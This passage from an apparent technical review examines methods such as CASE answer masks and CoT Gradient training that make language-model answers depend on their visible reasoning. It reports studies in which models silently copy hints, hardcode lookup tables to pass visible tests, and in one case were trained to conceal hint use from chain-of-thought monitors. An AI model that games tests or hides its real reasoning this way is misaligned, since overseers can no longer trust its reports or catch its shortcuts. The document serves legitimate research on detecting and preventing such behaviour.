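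Later systems try to handle a wider range of problems. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) combines four kinds of solver, so that a problem about categories and a problem about constraints can each go to a suitable one. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) begins with strict logic. The language model writes a set of facts Φ and a query q, and a solver checks whether Φ is consistent with q and with "not q". If Φ is consistent only with q, then q follows from the facts. If Φ is consistent with both, the facts do not settle the question. For these unsettled cases, and for those where the translation into logic contains a mistake, the system relaxes the logic and has the language model and the solver work together to find where the reasoning fails. It can then answer more questions, but the answers it reaches this way no longer follow strictly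 from what the model wrote.

*Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (2025) prompts the model to define the variables, translate the question into symbols and work through the symbols itself, without a solver. This may produce clearer reasoning on questions that a solver couldn't handle, but the model still sees the original question and can reach its answer without using the symbols.

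## Blocking the answer's direct access to the question

An attention mask changes less than a text bottleneck does, because the question stays in the sequence and only the answer tokens are kept from attending to its cached states. In CASE (Causal Alignment and Structural Enforcement), Wang and colleagues first fine-tune the model to answer from its reasoning, then apply such a mask whenever it writes an answer. Jia and colleagues use a similar mask [only during training](#training-updates-that-favour-the-path-through-the-reasoning), so their finished model can still read the question when it answers.

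### Four kinds of training example

Wang and colleagues built the ordinary dataset by having a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write reasoning and an answer for each training question, and keeping only the examples with correct answers. They then made three altered datasets. The table shows their method applied to the multiplication example.

| Dataset | Question | Reasoning | Answer | Tokens the loss covers |
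|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "What is 47 × 36?" | "47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282. The sum is 1,692." | 1,692 | Reasoning and answer |
| Counterfactual reasoning | "What is 47 × 36?" | "47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 292. The sum is 1,702." | 1,702 | Answer only |
| Misleading question | "What is 47 × 36? An MIT professor believes the answer is 1,702." | As in the ordinary example | 1,692 | Answer only |
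| Empty question | None | As in the ordinary example | 1,692 | Answer only |

In symbols, with primes for altered versions, the four losses are:

```
Ordinary:         −ln p(C|P) − ln p(A|P,C)
Counterfactual:   −ln p(A′|P,C′)
Misleading:       −ln p(A|P′,C)
Empty:            −ln p(A|∅,C)
```

Training minimises the equally weighted sum of these losses. The altered datasets carry no loss on the reasoning tokens, so they train the model to answer from false reasoning but not to write it.

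The counterfactual examples work because they pair one question with two answers. A model that ignores the reasoning can do no better than assign a 50% probability to each of 1,692 and 1,702, for a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69) on every example. A model that uses the reasoning can bring the loss close to zero. The drawback, as with contrastive decoding, is that the model learns to follow a mistake in its own reasoning instead of silently correcting it.

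The misleading examples train the model to disregard the professor's guess when it answers, but not to keep the guess out of its arithmetic, because the reasoning in these examples comes from a model that wasn't shown the guess. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the trained models followed hints less often.

The CASE paper offers a theoretical argument for its losses. For example, it proves that I(C;A), the information the reasoning carries about the answer, is at least H(A) plus the average of ln r(A|C), where r is any model that predicts the answer from the reasoning. Training on empty questions raises this lower bound. But I(C;A) here is a property of the training data, which stays fixed while the model learns, so a better predictor gives a closer estimate of it without increasing it. Support for CASE therefore depends on the experiments.

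### What the mask removes

The trained model writes its reasoning with full access to the question. When it starts its answer, the software sets the attention score between every answer token and every blocked question token to minus infinity, in every layer and attention head. The softmax function, which turns scores into weights, then gives the blocked tokens a weight of exactly zero and divides the weight among the remaining tokens. Suppose an answer token would have given 30% of its attention to the question, 60% to the reasoning and 10% to earlier answer tokens. With the question blocked, it gives 86% to the reasoning and 14% to the earlier answer tokens.

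Masking does not change the cached states of the reasoning tokens, and Wang and colleagues state that any question information already in those states remains there. They show formally that p(A|P,H) = p(A|H), where H is the cached states at the reasoning tokens, so the answer depends on the question only through H. A text bottleneck guarantees that it depends on the question only through the text. Wang and colleagues count information in H as having passed through the reasoning, but H could be a hidden channel for someone who can read the text but not the states.

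*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes such a detour in models that answer questions about images. In the early layers, attention copies the content of the question into the tokens between the question and the answer, including punctuation, and the answer token then reads those tokens. When the researchers blocked the answer token from reading the question directly in prompts that ended with the question, accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%. They therefore treat the block as a test of direct reading, not of all access to the question.

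CASE also leaves part of the question unmasked. On multiple-choice tasks, the answer options stay visible so that the model can match its conclusion to a letter. The options usually follow the question, so their cached states can carry its content to the answer without going through the reasoning. On true-or-false tasks, Wang and colleagues mask only 80% of the question's tokens, because the model needs some of them to identify the statement it is judging. The formal result assumes that the mask covers every question token, so it does not exactly describe either set-up.

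### Results on twelve combinations of model and task

Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a seven-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They used 500 test questions from each of four sets: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. They compared CASE with the original models and with three earlier fine-tuning methods. One of these methods, FRODO, by Paul and colleagues, has one model write the reasoning and another give the answer.

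They measured dependence with the [filler-token, truncation, indirect-effect and direct-effect tests](#testing-whether-the-model-needs-and-uses-its-visible-reasoning), each on a scale from 0 to 1. For the combined score, they subtracted the direct effect from 1, so that higher is always better, and took the geometric mean. The original Llama scored 0.042, 0.029, 0.962 and 0.358 on ARC-Easy, which gives:

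```
(0.042 × 0.029 × 0.962 × (1 − 0.358))^(1/4) ≈ 0.165
```

This model almost always changed its answer when it received reasoning for a different answer (0.962), but it also kept its answer 96% of the time when dots replaced the reasoning. The combined score is a geometric mean, which is sensitive to its smallest terms, so the two low numbers keep it low.

CASE raised the four measures to 0.636, 0.281, 0.976 and 0.002, for a combined score of 0.646. It had the best combined score in all 12 combinations of model and question set, beating the strongest competitor in each by an average of 37%. Its accuracy averaged 74.88%, against 74.80% for the most accurate competitor in each combination. This comparison is demanding because the most accurate competitor can differ between combinations.

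Nearly all of the improvement in Llama's score on ARC-Easy came from the filler and truncation tests. The changes in those two tests alone would have raised the score to about 0.58, whereas the fall in the direct effect alone would have raised it to about 0.18.

CASE took 4.55 seconds per question on ARC-Easy, compared with 3.14 for the original Llama and 13.71 for FRODO. The mask may not have caused the slowdown relative to Llama, since one fine-tuned competitor without a mask took 4.79 seconds.

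### Training compared with the mask

Wang and colleagues also tested the training and the mask separately, so CASE provides one of the few direct comparisons between teaching a model to use its reasoning and restricting what it can read. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Question set | Version | Accuracy | Filler | Truncation | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
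| ARC-Easy | Original | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.165 |
| | Training only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| | Mask only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.627 |
| | Both | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 |
| ARC-Challenge | Original | 86.2% | 0.136 | 0.087 | 0.972 | 0.324 | 0.297 |
| | Training only | 88.8% | 0.140 | 0.092 | 0.998 | 0.188 | 0.320 |
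| | Mask only | 84.4% | 0.560 | 0.295 | 0.978 | 0.028 | 0.630 |
| | Both | 86.8% | 0.624 | 0.292 | 0.984 | 0.008 | 0.650 |

The mask accounts for most of the gain. On its own, it raised the combined score in all 12 combinations, from an average of 0.46 to 0.65. Training alone lowered the score in seven of the 12 and reduced the average to 0.44. The mask and training together raised the average to 0.69.

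Training affected accuracy more than the mask did. The mask alone lowered Llama's accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 1.8 percentage points, which is only nine questions out of 500, but it lowered the distilled DeepSeek model's by 6.2 points there and 4.8 on ARC-Easy. Training more than made up the loss in each case. Over all 12 combinations, accuracy averaged 70.3% for the original models, 69.4% with the mask alone, and 74.9% with training, whether or not the mask was added. Much of the gain from training probably came from the ordinary examples, which show the model a stronger model's correct solutions to the same kind of problem. Wang and colleagues did not test the four training datasets separately, so the contribution of the three altered ones is unknown.

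Most of the apparent generalisation in the transfer results also comes from the mask, which works on any question set because the software imposes it. After training on StrategyQA, the three models had combined scores of 0.614, 0.626 and 0.696 on ARC-Easy, well above any competitor. With the mask and no training, they had scored 0.627, 0.580 and 0.647.

On ARC-Easy, training alone made Qwen follow altered reasoning more closely and altered questions less. The indirect effect rose from 0.886 to 0.992, and the direct effect fell from 0.404 to 0.148. Yet the filler score fell from 0.542 to 0.044. This may be because the training data always contain meaningful reasoning, so the model learns to follow such reasoning but can still answer from the question when there is none.

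### What the filler test measures under a mask

When dots replace the reasoning and the mask hides the question, the model has little left to answer from except the options, so its answer is bound to change often. With the mask on, the filler test therefore partly measures the effect of the mask itself. The truncation test has the same weakness, because its earliest cuts leave almost no text. These two tests drove the improvement in the combined score.

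The corruption tests on Viteri and colleagues' text bottleneck had a similar problem, and the results for CASE suggest another. A model that guesses at random on true-or-false questions changes its answer about half the time, but Qwen with CASE changed 99.8% of its answers on StrategyQA when dots replaced the reasoning. To reach that rate with valid answers, it would have to work out its original answer and give the opposite almost every time. More likely, it usually gave no readable answer, and the software counted that as a change. The original Qwen, which had direct access to the question, changed 92.6% of its answers in the same test, so the mask is not the only cause.

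Dots can disrupt a model even when it doesn't need the reasoning they replace. The original Qwen changed 54% of its ARC-Easy answers when dots replaced its reasoning, but its truncation score was only 0.021, even though that test includes a run with no reasoning. Removing the reasoning seems to have affected its answers much less than replacing it with dots.

Unstable answers tend to raise the combined score, whatever makes them unstable. The original distilled DeepSeek model got 26.0% of the LogiQA questions right, about what guessing among four options would give, yet its combined score of 0.692 was the highest of any original model. Near-random answers change easily when any part of the input changes, and in three of the four tests such changes count as dependence on the reasoning.

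Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, found another reason to be cautious about filler tests. They edited facts in a model's knowledge, then checked whether each test scored an explanation that matched the edited model higher than one that did not. A filler test that measured the change in the answer's probability picked the matching explanation in 82% of fact-checking cases. A version that recorded only whether the answer changed, as in CASE, did so in less than 1%, largely because it tended to give both explanations the same result. Averaging over 500 questions, as Wang and colleagues do, reduces this problem. However, even the probability version did worse than chance on an object-counting task, picking the matching explanation in only 43% of cases.

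### Visible answer options

If the question is hidden but the answer options stay visible, a model can still use them to work out the answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three sets of exam questions. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC. The models sometimes looked for an odd one out, but they also recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to reconstruct the missing question. In the ARC traces where a model tried to reconstruct the question, its version matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% when it was wrong.

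A masked model could therefore reach some answers from the options while ignoring its reasoning. The indirect-effect test gives some reassurance, since the masked models nearly always changed their ARC answers when given reasoning for another option. They can follow reasoning that conflicts with what the options suggest, but the original models could do this too.

All four question sets also have a fixed list of possible answers. A question that requires the model to produce a number such as 1,692, with no options listed, would be a cleaner test because the mask could cover the whole question. The answer would then have to come from the reasoning text or its cached states.

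### True-or-false questions

On StrategyQA, the tests give conflicting results, which the combined score does not show. The table compares the original models, the models after training alone, and full CASE.

| Model | Indirect effect: original | Training only | CASE | Direct effect: original | Training only | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.612 | 0.992 | 0.834 | 0.382 | 0.226 | 0.480 |
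| Qwen3-8B | 0.628 | 0.874 | 0.700 | 0.198 | 0.172 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 0.734 | 0.956 | 0.826 | 0.224 | 0.082 | 0.178 |

Training alone made all three models follow altered reasoning more and altered questions less, which is the purpose of CASE. Adding the mask undid part of the first improvement and reversed the second, leaving the question's direct effect larger in Llama and Qwen than in the original models. The combined score still rose because the filler and truncation scores went up, but unreadable answers inflate both of those scores.

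Wang and colleagues varied how much of the question the mask covered in the trained Llama. The direct effect rose from 0.226 without a mask to 0.294 with half the question masked, 0.480 with 80% masked and 0.650 with all of it masked. A fully masked question can't influence the answer through direct attention, so the measured effect must include something else. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble keeping to the right verdict when it can't see the statement. For example, the reasoning might establish that Aristotle died long before the first laptop, but the right verdict would still depend on whether the statement was that he used one or that he didn't. The changed question may also affect the answer through the cached states of the reasoning, which the model recomputes with the new question in view.

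CASE masks 80% because that setting gave the best accuracy, 76.6%, compared with 73.0% at 70% and 73.8% at 90%. These accuracies appear to come from the same test questions as the main results, and the jump at 80% looks like chance. With 70% masked, CASE's average accuracy would have been 74.6%, slightly below the strongest competitors instead of slightly above.

### Masking or deleting the question

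Deleting the question gives a stronger guarantee than masking, so Wang and colleagues tested whether masking has any advantage. Instead of applying the mask, they removed the question and had the CASE-trained Llama answer from the reasoning text and the options.

| Question set | Method | Accuracy | Direct effect | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Deletion | 93.8% | 0.202 | 0.374 |
| | Masking | 94.4% | 0.002 | 0.646 |
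| ARC-Challenge | Deletion | 85.6% | 0.180 | 0.444 |
| | Masking | 86.8% | 0.008 | 0.650 |

They conclude that masking is better because it preserves the states the model formed while reading the question. The differences in accuracy are three and six questions out of 500, so they are weak evidence that those states help.

The other figures are hard to reconcile with deleting the question. If the question is gone and the reasoning is fixed, changing the question should not affect the answer, yet the measured direct effect on ARC-Easy was 0.202. Random sampling or different options in the altered questions could produce some changes, but both also applied to the masked model, which changed only 0.2% of its answers.

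The filler test is just as puzzling. When the question was deleted and the reasoning replaced with dots, the model kept 63% of its ARC-Easy answers. It kept only 36% when the question was masked, although deletion should leave it with less information. Given its accuracy, the model must have got at least 56% of the questions right from the options alone in the deletion runs. Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-5, a far stronger model, did about as well from the options alone on their sample from ARC. Some trace of the question may have survived deletion, or the mask may garble the model's output when the reasoning is missing, which would inflate the filler score for masking. Either way, the gap in the combined score is not good evidence that masked answers depend more on the text.

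The low direct effect on ARC is more encouraging. When the question changed and the reasoning text stayed the same, the reasoning tokens' states could pick up information about the new question, but the masked models' answers hardly changed. So the states seldom overrode the text. However, most of the reasoning in that test pointed clearly to one option. The states could influence the answer much more if the reasoning were vague, such as "Multiply by the tens, multiply by the units, then add the two results." [Other experiments](#checking-enforced-reasoning-for-hidden-channels) have examined what information the states can carry.

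## Training updates that favour the path through the reasoning

The mask in CASE has to stay in place for as long as people use the model. Jia and colleagues constrain the model only during reinforcement learning, hoping that it will learn to answer from its visible reasoning and keep doing so afterwards. Models can also learn to answer by the direct path during reinforcement learning.

### How outcome rewards teach silent shortcuts

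In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes several responses, called rollouts, to each question. A program scores only the final answer in each rollout, not the reasoning, typically giving a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, turns these rewards into advantages much as Viteri and colleagues do for their text bottleneck, but it compares each response only with the others to the same question.

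Suppose the professor's guess for 47 × 36 is right, and the model writes four responses. One copies 1,692 after generic remarks that don't mention the professor, one copies it and says so, one calculates it correctly and one makes an arithmetic error. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.58. Training therefore reinforces the silent copy as much as the correct calculation. If guesses are right 75% of the time and the model's own arithmetic is right 40% of the time, copying gets almost twice the average reward of calculating, and mentioning the professor adds no reward.

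Leaving out some refinements, the update follows this gradient:

```
E[ advantage · ( ∇ ln p(C|P) + ∇ ln p(A|P,C) ) ]
```

The first term changes what reasoning the model writes, and the second changes how it answers given the question and that reasoning. The silent copy's reasoning contains no number, so the second term raises the probability of 1,692 mainly by making the model rely more on the question when it answers.

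Models readily learn such shortcuts. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for choosing wrong answers that a cue in the question pointed to. The model came to follow the cues more than 99% of the time, but the share of those responses that acknowledged the cue rose only from 8% to 11%. Following the cue was always rewarded in that experiment, which is a stronger incentive than a hint that is right 75% of the time. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a Gemma 3 1B model that scored 98% with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned a hint. They intended the model to conceal its use of hints, so the result is evidence that a small model can learn to do this, but not that it often happens by accident.

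The cue can be something that doesn't look like a hint. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each mathematics problem an index number that was also its answer. Qwen2.5-3B came to earn a higher reward than a model trained without the leak, but it failed once the number was missing or misleading. A GPT-4o monitor that read the reasoning was poor at spotting these shortcuts, with an F1 score of 0.62 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). A method that measured how early the model became certain of its answer scored 0.90.

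Training can also weaken dependence on the reasoning when there is no cue. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks. In a truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each token and compared the probability of the model's final answer at that point with its probability after the full reasoning. The average difference fell during training on 19 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1, meaning that truncation had little effect on the answer's probability.

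Yu and colleagues then trained the model on the same tasks without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had scored low on both this measure and sufficiency, the model that reasoned ended about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than the one that answered directly. On the other tasks, it ended 18 points more accurate. So the model didn't need the reasoning to learn the first group of tasks, and the reward didn't favour using it.

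However, ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always make reasoning less informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model on several kinds of data. They measured how well a monitor could detect from the reasoning whether a hint had changed the answer, multiplying the share of affected answers it caught by the share of unaffected answers it correctly cleared. This score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 training steps, depending on the data. Over the next 500 steps, the change from its earlier peak ranged from −0.04 to +0.09.

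Checkpoints with higher disclosure scores tended to have more attention to the question and less attention from the answer to the reasoning. So disclosure can improve without any sign that the answer depends more on the reasoning, although attention is weak evidence either way. In Qwen3-4B, however, higher scores also correlated with the answer more reliably following a changed conclusion in the reasoning, which suggests that the answer depended more on it.

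### Four changes to the policy update

Jia and colleagues leave the rollouts, rewards and advantages unchanged and modify only the last step, in which the software runs the model over each finished response and adjusts the weights. Their methods do not need a judge or monitor during training, whereas approaches that [change the reward](#rewarding-or-penalising-what-the-reasoning-says) usually do.

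The first method, the update mask, applies a mask like the one in CASE to the attention scores z, but only while the software computes the update:

```
zᵢⱼ ← −∞    for every answer token i and question token j
```

In the example with the correct guess, the update can no longer strengthen the direct link that lets the model silently copy 1,692 from the question into its answer. If the reasoning includes "The professor guessed 1,692, so I will go with it", the answer tokens can still attend to the number there, and the update strengthens copying from the reasoning. As the model gets better at copying from its reasoning, traces that contain the number should earn rewards more often, which would make the model write more of them. This could explain why mentions of hints rise under a method that never rewards them, but the experiments don't isolate the mechanism.

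The drawback of the update mask is that the update treats the answer tokens as though they were generated without access to the question, even though the model had access to it when it wrote the response.

The second method, the gradient mask, avoids this by leaving the forward pass alone and blocking only the learning signal:

```
z̃ᵢⱼ = sg(Gᵢⱼ zᵢⱼ) + (1 − Gᵢⱼ) zᵢⱼ
```

G is 1 for links from answer tokens to question tokens and 0 for all others. The stop-gradient function sg returns its input unchanged but has zero gradient. The method also blocks gradients through the question's value vectors along the answer-to-question links. Answer tokens can still attend to the question, but the update doesn't directly reinforce that attention.

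The third method, CoT Gradient, controls which tokens can change the weights. It replaces each linear layer, which normally computes Y = XW + b, with:

```
Y = (X ⊙ m) W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b
```

X holds the layer's inputs, one row per token. W is the weights and b is a constant offset. The mask m is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for question and answer tokens, and ⊙ multiplies each row by its mask value. The two products add up to XW, so the output is unchanged, but only the first product contributes to the gradient of W.

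For example, a layer might have a single weight and process one question token, one reasoning token and one answer token. Its inputs at these tokens are 1, 3 and 4, and the loss changes by 0.5, 0.1 and 1.0 per unit change in the corresponding outputs. The weight's ordinary gradient is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 + 1.0 × 4 = 4.8. CoT Gradient keeps only the reasoning token's term, 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

The answer's loss still affects what the model learns, because its gradient flows back through attention to the activations of the reasoning tokens. The model can therefore learn to process the reasoning in ways that make a rewarded answer more likely. But the same weights process every token, so a change learned from reasoning tokens can also alter how the model uses the question when it produces the answer.

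*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes something close to the reverse of CoT Gradient, in models trained on moral argumentation. When no policy gradient reached the thinking tokens, the answers repeated less of the thinking. This fits the idea that the choice of which tokens receive the learning signal affects how closely the answer is tied to the reasoning. However, an answer can repeat the wording of its reasoning without depending on it.

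The fourth method, FACT (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training), makes the question less reliable as a source. The software first computes the update loss L, then finds the small change δ* to the question's activations that would increase the loss most:

```
δ* = ε · sign(∇_δ L)    evaluated at δ = 0
```

The method adds δ* to the question's activations, recomputes the loss and updates the weights. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so with ε = 0.05, a gradient of (0.3, −2.0, 0.01) gives a change of (0.05, −0.05, 0.05). Jia and colleagues applied the change at the embedding layer, where tokens first become vectors, with ε = 0.05 for models of 1 and 4 billion parameters and 0.2 for one of 12 billion.

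FACT also disturbs the path through the reasoning, which it is meant to favour, because the reasoning tokens attend to the altered question too. But the text of the reasoning doesn't change, so a number written there should be disturbed less than one that appears only in the question.

In all four methods, the reasoning tokens can still attend to the question, so their cached states can carry information that the text leaves out. When a silent copy is rewarded, the update mask could even train the model to store the guess in those states, since the answer tokens can't get it from anywhere else. CoT Gradient trains the states of the reasoning tokens to support the answer, whether or not the text does. Any gain in measured dependence may therefore come partly from [a hidden channel](#checking-enforced-reasoning-for-hidden-channels).

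### Compute and memory

The two attention masks need the most computing resources of these methods on long texts. In the table, s is the length of the whole sequence, p the length of the question, d the length of the activation vectors, L the number of layers, n the number of attention heads per layer and ℓ the layer at which FACT alters the question.

| Method | Growth of extra computation | Growth of extra memory | Works with flash attention |
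|---|---|---|---|
| Update mask | s²nL | s²nL | No |
| Gradient mask | s²nL | s²nL | No |
| CoT Gradient | sd²L | sdL | Yes |
| FACT | (L − ℓ)sd² | pd | Yes |

Flash attention efficiently computes attention in blocks, without storing the grid of scores between every pair of tokens. The masks in Jia and colleagues' implementation need that grid. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the masks' overhead but only doubles the extra computation for the other two methods.

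Jia and colleagues found both masks infeasible for the general mathematics runs, where the longest sequences were 11,024 tokens, compared with 2,816 in code repair and 1,024 in arithmetic. The grid for the longest mathematics sequence has about 122 million entries for each attention head in each layer, roughly 15 times as many as in code repair and 116 times as many as in arithmetic. All the experiments ran on a single machine with four Nvidia H200 processors.

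This limit may be partly due to the software. The update mask follows a simple rule, so a version of flash attention that applied the rule block by block would not need to store the grid. The published figures are growth rates, not measured training times, so they don't show how much longer a run with CoT Gradient or FACT takes.

### Hinted arithmetic

The first experiment used Gemma 3 1B and the arithmetic problems with a Stanford professor's guess. With ordinary training and most of the four methods, overall accuracy levelled off near 75%, the score for copying every guess. All four methods made the guessed number appear in the reasoning much more often than ordinary training did. CoT Gradient also gave substantially higher accuracy than the others on problems with a wrong guess, so it seems to have both exposed the model's reliance on the guess and reduced it.

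The measure of mentions counts any trace that contains the guessed number. When the professor's guess is right, this includes traces that ignore the guess and calculate the answer. Three-quarters of the guesses in training were right, so part of the increase in mentions may come from traces that state their answer more often. Those traces would be more sufficient, but they wouldn't disclose anything about the hint.

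To test whether the number in the reasoning affected the answer, Jia and colleagues changed the hint in one place at a time. They flipped its sign, doubled it or replaced it with a random number, either in the question or in the reasoning, and measured the shift in the answer's probabilities as a KL divergence. They combined the two shifts into one score:

```
( KL_reasoning − KL_question ) / ( KL_reasoning + KL_question )
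```

If changing the reasoning shifts the answer by 0.6 nats and changing the question shifts it by 0.2 nats, the score is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. The score ranges from −1, when only the question affects the answer, to 1, when only the reasoning does.

The ordinary model's score became increasingly negative during training. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the score stayed near or above zero for all three kinds of change, so the answers followed the hint in the reasoning about as much as the hint in the question, or more. FACT also did better than ordinary training, but less uniformly. The models had full attention during this test, so the result can't be an effect of the mask itself, though it may be in tests of CASE.

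But the score may partly reflect the mention rate. If a trace doesn't contain the hint, there is no hint in it to change, and its score would be −1 however closely the model follows the other steps. The comparison is most informative for traces that contain the hint, where the model could take either route.

The four methods also did better than ordinary training on the [entropy and gradient metrics](#testing-whether-the-model-needs-and-uses-its-visible-reasoning). CoT Gradient had the clearest improvement in the two gradient shares, with less sensitivity to the question and more to the reasoning.

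### Code repair

In the second experiment, Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters received faulty programs and test cases, and earned a reward if their corrected program passed those tests. A model could earn the same reward by hardcoding, or writing a lookup table that returns the expected output for each visible test. Such a program usually fails on other inputs, so Jia and colleagues also ran hidden tests. In their published example, the prompt told the model not to use a lookup table.

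Models trained with any of the methods, including ordinary training, soon passed nearly all the visible tests. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 0.32, and lookup tables became more common as training went on. None of the four methods stopped the hardcoding, because hardcoded solutions still earned the full reward.

| Training method | Hardcoding in the answer | Hardcoding visible in the reasoning |
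|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Common | Almost never |
| Gradient mask | Common | Almost never |
| Update mask | Common | Much more often |
| FACT | Common | Much more often |
| CoT Gradient | Common | Much more often, and most consistently |

According to a language model judge, nearly all the CoT Gradient responses that used a shortcut also disclosed it. The overall pattern was the same in the 12-billion-parameter model, which is three times as large.

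The gradient mask may have failed here because, unlike in CoT Gradient, the answer tokens still update the weights, and those weights also govern how the answer attends to the question. The forward pass also still lets the answer tokens attend directly to the test cases. If this already makes the lookup table highly probable, little is left to learn from the reasoning. But this can't explain the failure alone, since CoT Gradient leaves the forward pass unchanged too, and it worked. The gradient mask did help in the arithmetic experiment, so blocking the learning signal along the direct links between question and answer may be enough for some tasks and not others.

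The published examples also show how little a model's reasoning has to reveal to count as transparent. The ordinary model's reasoning listed generic edge cases and suggested comparing sections of the grid with a sliding window, but its answer was a lookup table. The model trained with FACT wrote that the original program misread the grid's dimensions and that a corrected version followed. It then wrote out the lookup table in its reasoning, but never stated that it was hardcoding the tests. The reasoning had become a draft of the answer, much like a text bottleneck in which the model writes "The answer is C".

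Such a draft adds little for a monitor that can also read the final program, because the program contains the same table. Disclosing the strategy in the draft would be more useful when the output doesn't reveal it, such as when a model gives only a number or takes an action. The mathematics experiment is closer to that case.

### General mathematics

In the third experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math problems from DAPO-Math-17K without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 validation problems. They compared only CoT Gradient with ordinary training, because the two attention masks were impractical for long sequences. FACT did not have this limitation, but they did not test it here, so it is unknown whether its benefits carry over to unfamiliar hints.

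CoT Gradient matched ordinary training in accuracy on problems without hints throughout the run. This is the best evidence that the method need not reduce capability, because the model had up to 10,000 tokens per response and the task had no built-in shortcut. The two models followed wrong hints at similar rates, so learning to use the reasoning did not make the model better at rejecting bad information.

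As ordinary training progressed, models that followed a hint explicitly acknowledged it less often, and the hinted number also appeared less often in their reasoning traces. With CoT Gradient, the number appeared in about 90% of such traces by the end of training, and the rate of explicit acknowledgement held steady. Training included no hints, so the model can't have learned to mention them because doing so helped on similar problems.

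The 90% figure, like the mention rate in the arithmetic experiment, can overstate disclosure. A model that follows a hint gives the hinted number as its answer, so any trace that states the answer before finishing will contain that number. Explicit acknowledgement is a better measure, and CoT Gradient kept it from falling but did not clearly raise it.

With CoT Gradient, the reasoning also left less uncertainty about the answer, and the gradient shares moved from the question towards the reasoning. Both changes also appeared in responses that followed a wrong hint. However, Jia and colleagues didn't edit the hinted number in these traces to see whether the answer changed, so the only causal evidence that the answers use the number in the reasoning comes from the much smaller arithmetic model.

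### After the constraint is gone

A constraint that applies only in training does not guarantee that the deployed model will rely on its reasoning. The model is still an ordinary transformer whose answer tokens can attend to the question, so it can go back to using the question directly. [A mask at inference](#blocking-the-answers-direct-access-to-the-question), such as the one Wang and colleagues use, blocks that attention whatever the model's weights are.

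The update mask doesn't penalise the direct path. The software removes that path's links before it computes the loss, so the update contains no signal to weaken them. The model may keep any tendency it already had to copy from questions, and an unfamiliar prompt could trigger it. Further training with ordinary rewards could also strengthen it.

Jia and colleagues evaluated their models without the training constraints, so the effects last at least until the end of the run. The unfamiliar hints in the mathematics experiment add some evidence that the effects generalise. A stronger test, which Jia and colleagues did not run, would continue training a CoT Gradient model with ordinary updates on tasks where a shortcut the reasoning doesn't mention gets more reward than solving the task properly, then check whether the model's answers still depend on its reasoning.

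Turpin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on disclosure. They first fine-tuned Llama on reasoning edited to acknowledge two kinds of cue, which raised acknowledgement of other kinds of cue from 8% to 43%. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following cues, and acknowledgement rose to 94%. Only 6% of its responses were undetected shortcuts, compared with 88% for a model without the fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions was about 63%, against 65% for the model without fine-tuning, so the extra disclosure reduced accuracy only slightly.

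They also tried teaching the model to ignore cues. This worked until reinforcement learning began to reward following them, after which the model followed cues 99% of the time and acknowledged them in only 1% of cases. The contrast suggests that a trained habit is more likely to last if it doesn't reduce the reward. Answering through the reasoning can meet that condition, since copying a cue openly gets the same reward as copying it silently, but a reward for brevity could give silent copying a higher reward.

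There is some evidence that a model's dependence on its reasoning can survive training with ordinary rewards. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which the reasoning had hardly any effect on the answers after reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned the model on 64 reasoning traces from a stronger model, leaving out the final answers, and then trained it with ordinary rewards. By the end, the effect of the reasoning had risen to about 0.4 on their truncation measure, compared with about 0.05 without fine-tuning. Accuracy was also higher, perhaps because the traces taught the model a method it could not find by itself.

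Such tests need to run well past 300 training steps, because the early gains Xiong and colleagues measured often stalled or reversed after that point. They should also include easy problems, which the model can answer without its reasoning, and larger models, which can do more in a single pass. One direct check is to block the answer's access to the question in the finished model and measure how much the answer changes, as KL-DE does. If the model had stopped using the direct path from question to answer, the answer would barely change. Editing a reasoning step while leaving the question visible would test whether the answer depends on the written steps. It may not, even if the model ignores the direct path, because the cached states can carry what the answer needs.

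## Rewarding or penalising what the reasoning says

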